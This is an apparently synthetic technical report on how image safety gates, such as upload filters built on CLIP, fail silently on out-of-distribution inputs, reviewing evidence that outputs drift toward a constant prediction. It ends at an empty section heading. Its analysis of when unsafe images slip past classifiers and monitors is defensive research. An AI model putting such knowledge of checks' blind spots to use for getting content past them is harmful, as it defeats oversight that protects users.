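# Silent failure of out-of-distribution detection in vision classifiers used as safety gates

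## What a safety gate is and when its failure is silent

A safety gate is a classifier whose output determines whether a system passes or blocks an input. Websites run these classifiers on uploaded images, and developers of image generators run them on each output before the user receives it. Developers usually test a gate only on images that resemble its training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs that come from a different distribution so that the system can set them aside. When this detection fails, the gate keeps passing or blocking images that it has no basis for classifying, and its operators may get no warning.

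Several image gates are in wide use. *InGuard* (2026) lists the safety checker built into the image generator Stable Diffusion, the classifier Q16 for inappropriate content, NudeNet for nudity, and a classifier from LAION, an organisation that publishes web-scale training sets. Most such gates share a two-step design, which *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, and a small final component classifies that list as safe or unsafe. Four of the five conventional classifiers tested in *UnsafeBench* use CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, for the first step.

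### The running example and its vocabulary

An upload filter on a photo-sharing site is an example of a safety gate. For each image, the filter estimates the probability p that the image is unsafe. The site blocks the image if p reaches a threshold and publishes it otherwise. The filter's developers trained it on ordinary photographs labeled "safe" or "unsafe". *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) points out that one image can require different decisions under different rules. Here, the right label and decision for an image are the ones the site's own rules require.

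The filter computes p in three steps, written here in the notation of *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026). First, the network turns the image x into features φ(x), a vector of activations in a late layer. The final layer then multiplies the features by a weight matrix and adds a constant vector, z = Wφ(x) + b, to produce one number per class, called a logit. Finally, the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. With two classes, p = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit, so p is 0.5 when the logits are equal and about 0.03 when the "safe" logit is larger by 3.5.

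Confidence is the largest class probability, here the larger of p and 1 − p, so a p of 0.03 means a confidence of 0.97. It measures how strongly the output favors one class and does not compare the image with the training data. Confidence also differs from distance to the threshold. If the threshold is below one half, the site will block some images for which "safe" is the more probable class.

Developers can add an OOD detector to the filter. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for such detectors, describes a detector that gives each image a score and flags it if the score reaches the detector's own threshold. The usual measure of the score's quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting as half. Suppose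 two OOD images score 0.9 and 0.4, and two ordinary images score 0.5 and 0.1. The OOD image scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks out-of-distribution inputs above in-distribution ones. A perfect detector scores 1, and chance gives 0.5. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by how far their features were from the training features, and got an AUROC of 0.537. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a detector with an excellent score still flags nothing if its operators set the threshold too high.

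### Images unlike the training data

Machine learning commonly relies on the assumption that test data come from the same distribution as the training data, which Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input violates this assumption. Under Zhang and colleagues' strict definition, a distribution is OOD if some region contains almost all of its probability mass and practically none of the training distribution's. Pictures of cars are OOD in this sense for a classifier of animals.

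In many cases, it is less clear whether an image is out-of-distribution. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. One network's accuracy fell from 93.7% at a brightness factor of 1 to 80.4% at 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. No point on that scale marks where the images stop being in-distribution.

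Brightening is a covariate shift, a change in appearance that leaves the correct label unchanged. Noise, a new camera or a cartoon style can also cause covariate shift. Semantic shift is a change in what the images show. Researchers disagree over whether covariate shift counts as OOD. Zhang and colleagues say it doesn't, because a classifier ought to recognise a blurry dog as a dog. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some changes leave too little usable information in the image, and that the system should then flag the image and discard the prediction. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes a position between these two, based on failure detection, which aims to flag a classifier's wrong decisions whatever caused them. It treats a covariate-shifted image as in-distribution only if the classifier gets it right. This report uses OOD for both kinds of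 shift because the wider meaning is more practical for a gate, where a picture too dark to read is a problem whatever it shows.

Semantic shift works a little differently for a gate than in most of the research. Li and colleagues give the example of a cat-dog classifier that receives an airplane. Neither label is right, and Guérin and colleagues accordingly treat a correct answer on a new class as impossible. An upload filter, however, has only two labels, and nearly everything falls under one of them. A type of weapon that was absent from the training data still has a correct label under the site's rules. Under the scheme in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022), this would be a sub-class shift, like an unfamiliar species of ape for a classifier that separates apes from bears. The filter can therefore be right about content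 it was never trained on, and its errors on that content can be counted.

OOD images also vary in how closely they resemble the training data. Near-OOD images resemble it closely, and far-OOD images hardly at all. *COOkeD* (2025) defines near-OOD images as those that differ only in content, and far-OOD images as those that also look markedly different. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 benchmark, the near group consists of other small pictures of objects, and the far group includes handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. For the upload filter, a photograph of an unfamiliar household tool would be near-OOD, and a thermal-camera image or a scanned page of sheet music would be far-OOD.

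The way test sets are grouped complicates much of the evidence on detectors. For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, Zhang and colleagues found content too ambiguous for sorting the test sets into near and far, so they grouped them by how well existing detectors did on them. "Far" in that benchmark therefore partly means "easy to detect", and a high score on the far group cannot by itself show that distance makes detection easy.

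### What makes a failure silent

In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) use "silent failure" only for a wrong prediction with a high confidence score, where the score that should have caught the classifier's error fails too. A gate may have safeguards other than a confidence score, so this report defines silent failure more broadly, as a wrong gate decision that no score, detector or monitor flags.

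| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Right decision** | False alarm: the site spends effort on an image the gate handled correctly | Normal operation |
| **Wrong decision** | Caught failure: someone can still correct the decision | Silent failure |

An alarm is a signal that the gate may be unreliable. Blocking an image is not an alarm, because it is one of the gate's two normal outputs. Whether a failure is silent therefore depends on the whole system around the classifier. Bungert and colleagues show a misclassified image from a clinical centre outside the training data, along with two confidence scores for the prediction. A gate using the softmax confidence, which was low, would have caught the error, but one using a score the network learned during training, which was high, would have let it through.

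*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of checks that can raise an alarm: whether the system is within the operating conditions it was designed for, whether an input departs from the training data, and whether the model is likely to be wrong on that input. On the photo site, a rule that rejects files below a minimum resolution checks operating conditions. An OOD detector looks for departure from the training data, and a low-confidence flag is meant to catch likely errors. The last two can give different results because a model may classify an unfamiliar image correctly or make a mistake on a familiar one.

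All these checks can look at one image at a time. A monitor can also compare batches, for instance by comparing the share of uploads that the filter blocked this week with last month's share. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) note that machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently" and examine statistical tests for a shift between two sets of data. Such a test may reveal a thousand bad decisions that raised no alarm individually, but it won't identify which ones were wrong, and the site may already have published the images. A handful of bad decisions among a million uploads would barely change the averages, so the test would probably miss them.

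A gate fails open if it passes an input that it cannot judge and fails closed if it blocks one. The upload filter has no output for "cannot judge", so unless its designers add a rule, whether it fails open or closed depends on which side of the threshold p falls. Failing open makes the system less safe, while failing closed reduces its availability, a term Guérin and colleagues borrow from dependability engineering for a system's readiness to deliver a correct service.

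Three uploads test the definition.

Suppose an image reaches the filter as uniform black, p comes out low, and the site publishes the upload. If the upload really is black, the decision is right, although the filter had nothing to go on. If a decoding fault blanked an unsafe picture that visitors' browsers will display properly, the filter received the same pixels and gave the same output, but the decision is wrong, and the failure is silent if nothing flags it. The definition of a silent failure therefore has to apply to the upload itself, not to the pixels the classifier received. If the site's rules also require it to hold any image it cannot read, publishing the upload was wrong in both cases.

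**The site blocks an unfamiliar harmless image.** A biologist uploads a microscope picture of stained tissue, and p comes out high. The gate has failed closed, but the error is still silent if no alarm is raised. The biologist may appeal, which would alert the operators late and from outside the system, whereas someone whose unsafe image got through has no reason to appeal.

**A correct decision on an OOD image.** The site passes a harmless engineering diagram that resembles nothing in the training data. The decision is correct, so there is no failure, whether or not an OOD detector flags the image. A flag would correctly identify the diagram as OOD but would be a false alarm about the decision. The correct pass is weak evidence that the filter works, because a filter that returned the same low p for every image would also have passed the diagram. Testing unsafe images equally unlike the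 training data would distinguish a working filter from that one.

### The argument in five premises

That last possibility, a filter with one answer for everything unfamiliar, is at the centre of the case that safety gates fail silently. The argument has five premises:

1. The gate meets images far from its training data.
2. On those images its output drifts toward a constant, namely the single prediction that would minimise average training loss if the network took no account of its input (the optimal constant solution, or OCS).
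3. The threshold turns that constant into a pass.
4. No detector flags the image.
5. No monitor notices.

If all five conditions hold, the gate passes all images from far outside its training data, and each unsafe one is a silent failure.

Each premise can fail separately. A site that accepts only passport photographs from its own booths may rarely receive a far-OOD image. A network may give confident and varied answers on unfamiliar images instead of drifting toward a constant, though it can still fail silently in a different way. The constant may lie on the blocking side of the threshold, in which case the gate fails closed. A detector may catch the images on which the output has drifted, or a monitor may detect an unusual run of near-identical values of p. Evidence for one premise does little to support the others, and a gate's operators can prevent this particular failure by making any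 one premise false.

*UnsafeBench* supplies the most direct evidence for the premise about the images gates receive. Qu and colleagues collected real photographs from LAION's web data and AI-generated images from the gallery Lexica, labelled them by hand, and compared existing gates on each set. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are truly unsafe with the share of unsafe images that the gate flags. On sexual content, Stable Diffusion's filter fell from 0.833 on photographs to 0.727 on generated images, and NudeNet, which was trained on real photographs, fell from 0.650 to 0.596. MultiHeaded, a classifier trained on generated images, rose from 0.692 to 0.815. This reversal suggests that the mismatch with the training data lowered the scores, and not simply that generated images are harder to classify.

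Qu and colleagues also turned unsafe photographs into oil paintings and grids of smaller pictures, and the classifiers were generally correct less often as the changes grew stronger. That test used only 17 originals, all of which the classifiers had already judged correctly, so accuracy could not rise.

These are mostly near shifts. A painting of a nude is still recognisably a picture of a person, and the results show gates losing accuracy but not drifting to a constant output. The collection did include stranger images. Qu and colleagues marked 2,786 of the 12,932 images they gathered as neither safe nor unsafe, mainly noise such as blurred pictures and illegible text. They had searched for images with unsafe keywords, so the proportion is a poor guide to an ordinary site's uploads. They also left the 2,786 images out of the evaluation, so the benchmark has no results for the inputs closest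 to the blank frame. Gates clearly do receive images unlike their training data, but each operator has to check the gate's own traffic to find out how often it receives images far from that data.

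## Evidence that predictions drift toward a constant

The upload filter has to produce a value of p even for an image far from its training data. The argument's second premise is that this value moves toward one fixed prediction, whatever the image shows. Kang, Setlur and colleagues proposed this and ran the main experiments on it in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024.

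### The hypothesis

The fixed prediction is the OCS, the constant output f with the lowest average loss over the training labels, where the loss is the penalty for an output given the right label:

OCS = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

Here N is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the label of example i, and L is the loss. The formula does not use the images. Most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy loss, for which the OCS is the share of each label in the training data. If 3% of the upload filter's training photographs are labeled "unsafe", its OCS is p = 0.03.

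Kang and colleagues hypothesize that a network's outputs tend to approach the optimal constant solution (OCS) as inputs become less likely under the training distribution. They limit the hypothesis to high-dimensional inputs, such as images, and to shifts that don't change the relation between input and label.

Most researchers had instead believed that networks behave erratically on OOD inputs and give wrong answers with high confidence. Part of the reason is geometric, and Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, still treat it as an established limit of neural networks. A network of piecewise-linear units divides the input space into regions and applies one linear formula in each. The outermost regions are unbounded, so the output can keep growing linearly as the input moves farther out. But pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, which limits how far a real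 image can go in any direction, and the geometry alone does not determine how the network behaves within those limits.

In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had already reported evidence against the belief, finding that classifiers tend to be less confident on OOD inputs than on ordinary ones. Kang and colleagues see this as one case of a broader drift toward the OCS. Training labels usually spread over many classes, so a classifier that drifts toward the OCS also loses confidence. They claim only that this tends to happen. An earlier workshop version of their paper was titled *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously (Most of the Time)*, and the final paper includes counterexamples, such as images that an attacker has altered.

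### How the experiments worked

Kang and colleagues trained networks on seven image datasets and one text dataset, and tested each network on data that differed from its training set.

| Training data | Network | Shifted test data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | Synthetic corruptions of increasing strength | Cross-entropy, squared error |
| ImageNet, cut to 200 classes | ResNet50 | ImageNet-R (the same classes in other artistic styles) and ImageNet-Sketch | Cross-entropy, squared error |
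| OfficeHome product pictures | ResNet50 | Photographs, clip art and art | Cross-entropy, squared error |
| BREEDS living-17 | ResNet18 | New subclasses of the same classes | Cross-entropy, squared error |
| BREEDS non-living-26 | ResNet18 | New subclasses of the same classes | Cross-entropy, squared error |
| Amazon reviews | DistilBERT | Reviews by other users | Cross-entropy, squared error |
| SkinLesionPixels | ResNet34 | Skin images of patients from other countries | Gaussian |
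| UTKFace, faces with ages | VGG-style network | Blurred faces | Gaussian |

The cross-entropy models predicted a probability for each class. The squared-error models predicted a reward for each possible answer and for abstaining. Where the label was a number, the model predicted a mean and a standard deviation, with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood as its loss, which penalises a wrong mean more heavily when the predicted spread is narrow. Kang and colleagues repeated the training five times to see how much the results varied.

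All the image models were convolutional networks. DistilBERT, a small language model, was the only transformer, so the paper's evidence on transformers comes entirely from text.

Kang and colleagues measured how far a test set was from the training data by training a linear classifier to tell images from the two sets apart. The classifier used features from a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet and was trained on equal numbers of images from each set. The OOD score is the classifier's average predicted probability that a test image comes from the test set. A score of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart, and a score of 1 means it separates them perfectly.

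Kang and colleagues also measured the distance between the network's predictions and the OCS, computing it for each input and then averaging over the test set. For the cross-entropy and Gaussian models, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only when they match. For the squared-error models, they used the squared difference.

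For the upload filter with an OCS of 0.03, the KL divergence for one image is p ln(p/0.03) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.97). The divergence is 3.4 at p = 0.99 and 1.1 at p = 0.5. It is only 0.009 at p = 0.01, because a confident "safe" prediction is already close to the constant.

### What the outputs did

Kang and colleagues first illustrated the pattern on two small datasets. They trained a four-layer network on upright handwritten digits from MNIST and tested it on sixes rotated by increasing angles. They trained another network on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested it on images of automobiles with increasing noise. In both cases, the average prediction moved closer to the optimal constant solution (OCS) with each increase in rotation or noise. For a cross-entropy model on these datasets, the OCS gives roughly equal probability to all ten classes.

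The main experiments measure each input's distance from the optimal constant solution (OCS) before averaging, so confident predictions for different classes can't cancel out and look like a drift toward the OCS. If ten noisy images each received a confident prediction for a different class, the average prediction would give equal weight to all ten classes, even though each individual prediction was far from a flat OCS. Averaging the distances instead would give a large value.

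In those experiments, test sets with higher OOD scores generally had predictions closer to the OCS. The ImageNet comparison is the most useful for a photo site because its shifts are natural. The held-out photographs come from the training distribution, while ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch contain paintings, cartoons and line drawings of the same kinds of objects. The ResNet50's predictions were closer to the OCS on the shifted sets than on the photographs, so drift also occurs without artificial changes such as added noise or rotation.

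A simpler explanation is that unfamiliar inputs shrink a network's outputs toward zero. When all of a classifier's logits are near zero, every class gets about the same probability. This uniform prediction is also the OCS if the classes are equally common in training, so the cross-entropy results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 fit both explanations.

The Gaussian models help distinguish drift toward the best constant prediction (the OCS) from outputs merely shrinking toward zero. Kang and colleagues also trained these models on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using numeric labels in place of classes. For the digits 0 to 9 in equal numbers, the best constant prediction has a mean of 4.5 and a variance of 8.25, whereas a network that recognises a digit can predict a variance near zero. If the outputs merely shrank, the predicted variance should fall as the images became stranger, but it rose. If a network outputs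 the logarithm of the spread, shrinkage could also widen the spread by moving a negative logarithm toward zero, but only up to a spread of 1. The squared-error models also drifted toward the OCS. On CIFAR-10 it was −3.5 for each class, and noise moved the outputs toward that value, not toward zero.

### Weaknesses in the measurements

Each result is an average over a whole test set, but a gate decides on one image at a time. If the average distance to the OCS halves, every image may have moved halfway, or half the images may have reached the OCS while the rest stayed as confident as before. The paper's error bars don't show which happened, because they measure variation between training runs rather than between images. Several of the trends also rest on very few points. Each BREEDS dataset has only one shifted test set, so its trend is a comparison of two averages.

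Kang and colleagues note that the OOD score can be high for images on which the network works well. If a site tested its upload filter only on beach photographs, the linear classifier could easily separate them from the varied training set, even though that set included thousands of beaches. The score also cannot exceed 1, which it reaches when the linear classifier separates the two sets perfectly. Beyond that point it no longer distinguishes a line drawing from a scanned page of sheet music, so it is a poor measure for the far-OOD images that matter most to the argument.

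Kang and colleagues also warn that the distance to the OCS is informative only if the test sets have similar label proportions. This is a serious restriction for a gate with few unsafe training examples. For example, if an upload filter always gives p = 0.99 to unsafe images and 0.01 to safe ones, its average distance to the OCS is about 1.0 on a batch with 30% unsafe images but 0.11 on a batch with 3%, even though the filter behaves identically in both. To measure drift in such a filter, a developer would have to compare distances separately for unsafe and safe images.

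The Amazon result is the weakest of the eight. To amplify the shift, Kang and colleagues kept only the test reviews that the model had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on ordinary data, so this selection would bring the average prediction closer to the OCS without any shift. The Amazon experiment was also the only one that tested a transformer.

None of the experiments involved a two-class image classifier with a rare "unsafe" class, which is the usual form of a safety gate. This gap matters because drift toward the OCS would move the upload filter's p to 0.03, while simple shrinking would move it to 0.5. With equally common classes, both lead to the same flat output. The Gaussian and squared-error results are a reason to expect 0.03, but they come from networks with other losses. The natural image shifts were also fairly mild, and none of the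 image datasets contained anything like a blank frame or a page of text.

### Whether the constant is the OCS

Tests with strong noise complicate the claim that the constant is the OCS. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) asked people and three networks to sort images with increasing amounts of noise into 16 categories. Under strong noise, AlexNet and GoogLeNet answered "bottle" for practically every image. The preferred category usually changed between networks or experiments, and it did not match the most common categories in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the answers were not converging to the training proportions.

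Their data do not refute the hypothesis, because they recorded only the category each network chose, not the probability it assigned, and even a nearly flat output has a highest value. For example, *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) reports that on 100 images of random noise, the ImageNet classifier Inception-v4 gave its top class, "kite", an average probability of only 0.084, and its top five classes together 0.196. With a thousand equally common classes, the OCS would give 0.001 to each. The output did not match the OCS, but it was much closer to it than a confident prediction would be.

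Networks also differ in the constant they approach. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) tested four ImageNet networks on 1,000 noise images each, with the same mean and variance as real images. BN-Inception classified 99.3% of them as "chain mail", VGG16 98.9% as "doormat", DenseNet121 93.6% as "prayer rug", and ResNet50 78.8% as "window screen". Networks trained on the same ImageNet labels have the same OCS, so the difference must come from the networks themselves or their training. These classes all have a grid-like texture, so the networks may predict them simply because the noise looks a little like them.

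A departure of this size could change a gate's decision. Inception-v4's odds for "kite" were about 90 times the odds under the OCS. If the odds of "unsafe" in the upload filter rose by the same factor, p would go from 0.03 to about 0.74. This comparison is probably pessimistic, since "kite" was the most extreme of a thousand classes and a gate has only two. But a developer cannot predict from the base rate alone where a particular gate's output will settle.

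### Newer and larger models

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Kang and colleagues' measurement on large vision transformers or on pretrained image encoders such as CLIP. This gap matters because many of the gates in *UnsafeBench* use CLIP. Recent work on related properties gives mixed hints.

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three recent model families, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, with three older ones on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it. They measured calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Distribution shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in all six families. This is compatible with drift toward a constant, because confidence can fall while accuracy falls faster.

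ConvNeXt's results imply that it lost some confidence under shift. On ordinary ImageNet images, its accuracy was 86.2% and its mean confidence was about 9 percentage points lower, near 77%. It remained underconfident under severe shift, so wherever its accuracy dropped below 77%, its mean confidence must have dropped below 77% too. This drop is consistent with drift toward the OCS, but calibration figures cannot show how close the outputs came to it.

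In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) studied 44 ImageNet models, including pretrained transformers, and found that OOD images do not generally produce smaller features than ordinary images. Kang and colleagues' explanation of the drift depends on such shrinking. Black and single-color images often did produce small features, so large encoders may drift on a blank frame but not on a detailed photograph of something unfamiliar.

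Outside vision, *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) gives a proof about a type of network that reads a table of labelled examples and predicts labels for new rows. If some new rows are so far from the table that the network weights all the labelled examples in nearly the same way for each one, they all receive the same prediction. The network's accuracy on those rows is then the share for which that prediction is right. The proof assumes this extreme case and does not show how often real data reach it, or that the constant is the OCS. But the consequence for accuracy would apply to any gate with a constant output. For example, a filter that answers "safe" to everything scores 99% on a batch in which 99% of the images are harmless.

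*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports the closest thing to a controlled test of where the constant comes from, though it used text rather than images. The experimenters fine-tuned copies of the language model Llama 2 7B on questions with four answer options. The copies differed only in which answers accompanied the unfamiliar questions in the fine-tuning data. As test questions became more unfamiliar, one copy's predictions approached equal probability for all four options, while another's approached 50% for B and 50% for C, a split that shrinking outputs cannot explain.

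In that experiment, the constant followed the labels on the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, not the average over all labels. If image gates built on pretrained encoders behave similarly, the filter's output on strange uploads would depend on the labels of the strangest training images rather than on the overall base rate. If those images were mostly blurred or unreadable pictures that annotators had marked "safe", p could settle well below 0.03.

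## Why the drift happens

A gate's output on an unfamiliar image depends on how much of the image's signal reaches the final layer, and on what the network outputs when almost none does. Kang and colleagues propose that the later weight matrices largely cancel the features of such an image, so the network's built-in constants, which are the same for every image, determine most of the output. Together, those constants give roughly the OCS.

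The cancelling explains why unfamiliar images receive similar outputs, but not why those outputs should lie near the base rate. The four ImageNet networks that each assigned noise images to a different class show that outputs can be similar without being near the base rate.

### How the signal shrinks

Each layer i of a network multiplies its incoming features φᵢ(x) by a weight matrix Wᵢ, adds a vector of constants bᵢ called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ, producing σ(Wᵢφᵢ(x) + bᵢ). The image x affects the product Wᵢφᵢ(x) but not the biases bᵢ.

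A weight matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions, called singular directions, and it multiplies the length of a feature vector along each one by that direction's stretch factor. A vector along a direction with a factor near zero almost disappears. The matrix's rank is the number of directions with a nonzero factor. Kang and colleagues observe that trained matrices often stretch only a few directions strongly, and that the features of training images lie mostly along those directions.

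The way networks learn helps explain this alignment. *When to Trust a PFN* derives that, for one training image, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the final weight matrix is (p − y)φ(x)ᵀ, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities, y has a 1 for the right label and a 0 for every other, and φ(x) is the image's feature vector. Training on an image therefore adds a multiple of its features to every row of the matrix. The gradient has the same form in earlier fully connected layers, with a different error vector in place of p − y. If no training image's features have a component along a direction, no gradient step strengthens the weights along it.

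Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step and so gradually weakens the directions that training does not reinforce. Weight decay cannot be the whole cause, because Kang and colleagues did not use it for the OfficeHome, skin-lesion and face models, and those drifted too.

An unfamiliar image usually activates some familiar directions and some others. The part of the signal outside the familiar directions shrinks at each layer. For example, if every weight matrix preserves the familiar directions and halves everything else, that part has an eighth of its original length after three layers, while each layer has added its biases at full size.

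### A worked example with a rank-one matrix

The extreme case is a matrix that responds to a single direction. Suppose the upload filter's final layer receives two features and has the weight matrix

W = [3, 4; −3, −4]

The first row of the matrix gives the "unsafe" logit and the second gives the "safe" logit. Both rows are multiples of (3, 4), so the matrix has rank one and its output depends only on the feature vector's component along (0.6, 0.8). The biases are −1.75 for "unsafe" and 1.75 for "safe", which contribute −3.5 to the logit difference d. The table shows four images whose feature vectors all have length 1. The features can be negative to keep the numbers simple.

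| Image | Features φ | Share of squared length along (0.6, 0.8) | Wφ | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe training photograph | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (5, −5) | 6.5 | 0.998 |
| Safe training photograph | (−0.6, −0.8) | 1 | (−5, 5) | −13.5 | 0.000001 |
| Partly unfamiliar image | (1, 0) | 0.36 | (3, −3) | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Unfamiliar image | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (0, 0) | −3.5 | 0.03 |

The unfamiliar image's feature vector is as long as the others but perpendicular to the one direction the matrix responds to. The product of the matrix and the vector is therefore zero, and the biases alone give p = 0.03. Any other image with a perpendicular feature vector would get the same value. The partly unfamiliar image's vector has 36% of its squared length along the familiar direction, which is still enough to give p = 0.92. In this example, the output approaches 0.03 only when most of the overlap with the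 familiar direction is gone.

### What Kang and colleagues measured

Kang and colleagues looked for this process in their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, again using rotated digits and noisy pictures. They measured three quantities.

The relative norm at each layer is the average of ‖Wᵢφᵢ(x)‖², the squared length of the signal after multiplication by Wᵢ, divided by the same average for ordinary images. A ratio of 1 means no shrinkage. In the later layers, the ratio fell consistently as the rotation or noise increased, and it fell more the deeper the layer.

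**Share inside the top singular directions.** At one layer j they computed how much of each feature vector lies along the directions that the next matrix stretches most:

‖φⱼ(x)ᵀ V Vᵀ‖² / ‖φⱼ(x)‖²

The columns of V are the top singular directions. The share is 1 if the features lie entirely along those directions and 0 if the features are perpendicular to all of them. The share also fell as the images became more distorted, which links the shrinkage to a change in the features' direction.

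Replacing Wₖφₖ(x) with zero at one of the final layers k, and running the rest of the network on the biases alone, produced an output close to the OCS for both the cross-entropy and the squared-error models.

The squared-error result is the stronger evidence for the OCS. Equal biases, even all zeros, would produce the flat cross-entropy OCS. They would not produce the squared-error OCS, which is −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, so the network must have learned those values in training.

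Kang and colleagues then repeated the analysis on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using the artistic renditions and sketches as shifted images, and found the same trends. They also tested whether normalization layers, which rescale signals inside a network, would undo the shrinkage. They trained a small network on MNIST and AlexNet on CIFAR-10 without normalization, with batch normalization and with layer normalization, and found similar trends in every version.

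Most of this evidence is correlational. As the images become more distorted, the signal shrinks and the output drifts, but Kang and colleagues did not restore the signal to its normal length to test whether the drift would stop. Their counterexamples do support the link, since inputs whose features grew also moved away from the OCS.

Müller and Hein's finding that OOD images do not generally have smaller features in large ImageNet models counts against the simplest version of this account. It does not rule out the mechanism, which depends on Wφ(x), the signal after multiplication by the weights. As in the worked example, a full-length feature vector can produce almost no output if it points in a direction that W maps close to zero. To settle the question for a large pretrained encoder, a developer would have to measure Wφ(x) in the gate's final layer as well as the length of φ(x).

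### Why the constants might match the base rate

Ordinary training partly ties the final biases to the base rate. The gradient for these biases is the average of p − y over the training set, which reaches zero when the average predicted probability of each class equals that class's share of the labels. For the upload filter, that happens when the average p on the training photographs is 0.03.

But this condition limits only the average prediction, so the output at zero signal can take almost any value. With biases of zero, the filter in the worked example would give an unsafe training photograph d = 10 and a safe one d = −10. If 3% of the photographs are unsafe, the average p would still be 0.03, and the filter would still classify every photograph correctly. On the unfamiliar image, though, p would be 0.5. The two versions of the filter behave almost identically on ordinary photographs,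 so testing on such photographs would not show a developer which constant the filter had learned.

The explanation therefore depends on the measurement at a late layer, which shows that training produced constants near the OCS in those networks, even though accurate predictions on ordinary images did not require this.

### The theory for deep networks

Kang and colleagues also analyse a simplified network mathematically. It has L layers with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, and one output f(x), whose sign gives the class. The labels y are +1 and −1. The network has no biases, so zero features produce a zero output. It is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. Training uses the exponential loss, exp(−y f(x)), and gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

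#### Training images need large features

Suppose the network fits every training example with a margin of at least γ, so that y f(x) ≥ γ. The remaining layers can stretch the features at layer j by at most a constant factor C₀, so an output of size γ requires features of length at least γ/C₀. Kang and colleagues use a standard margin generalization bound to extend this result to new in-distribution images. With high probability, the average feature length on those images is at least (γ − e)/C₀, where the error term e shrinks as the training set grows.

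#### Other images can lose their signal

For losses such as the exponential loss, earlier work showed that gradient flow tends toward the smallest weights that achieve a given margin. In deep, wide networks, weights this small concentrate in very few directions. Kang and colleagues conclude that each matrix approaches rank one, which leaves a single direction per layer along which a signal can pass. If OOD features at any layer have an average component of at most ε along that direction, the average size of the final output is at most about

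C₀(ε + C₂^(−1/L) √((L + 1)/L))

where C₂ is another constant.

The bound is weaker than this description suggests. Its second term approaches 1, not 0, as the network gets deeper. The theorem sets the training margin at 1, so even with ε = 0 the bound allows an OOD image to produce an output as large as that margin. The proof contains a tighter expression that goes to zero with depth, but it reaches that expression by absorbing a factor of √2, which does not shrink with depth, into a term that does. With the factor kept, the argument shows that the top direction accounts for at least about half of a matrix's squared size, averaged over the layers of a very deep network. That concentration is strong, but it does not force the output to zero.

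The theorem also assumes that training reaches the best possible solution, which gradient flow does not guarantee. It describes what happens if OOD features miss the special direction. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that these features do miss it, because training never adjusts the network to OOD inputs, and they rely on the experiments for support.

#### Margin points determine the bias

To study the constants, Kang and colleagues add one bias b to the final output. They prove that if training converges in direction, b is proportional to the sum of the labels of the margin points, which are the training examples that the network classifies with the smallest margin.

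The bias therefore reflects the base rate only if the margin points have the same label proportions as the whole training set. Suppose the upload filter has 100 margin points, labeled +1 for "unsafe" and −1 for "safe". If 3 are unsafe, matching the base rate, the sum is −94 and the bias favors "safe". If 50 are unsafe, the sum is 0 and the bias favors neither label. If 60 are unsafe, the sum is +20 and the bias favors "unsafe", although 97% of the training photographs are safe.

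In a gate, a rare class could plausibly make up a much larger share of the margin points than of the training set, because a boundary with the largest possible margin normally has margin points on both sides. In an upload filter, the hardest photographs might be medical images and classical nudes on one side and mild pornography on the other, in roughly equal numbers. If so, the output on unfamiliar images would drift toward 0.5 or beyond.

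Even with matching proportions, the theorem would not predict p = 0.03. The proof establishes only whether b grows in the positive or negative direction, and its size keeps increasing as training continues. The theory can therefore support the claim that the constant lies on the "safe" side, but the evidence that its value is close to the base rate comes from the experiments.

### Missing features and discarded features

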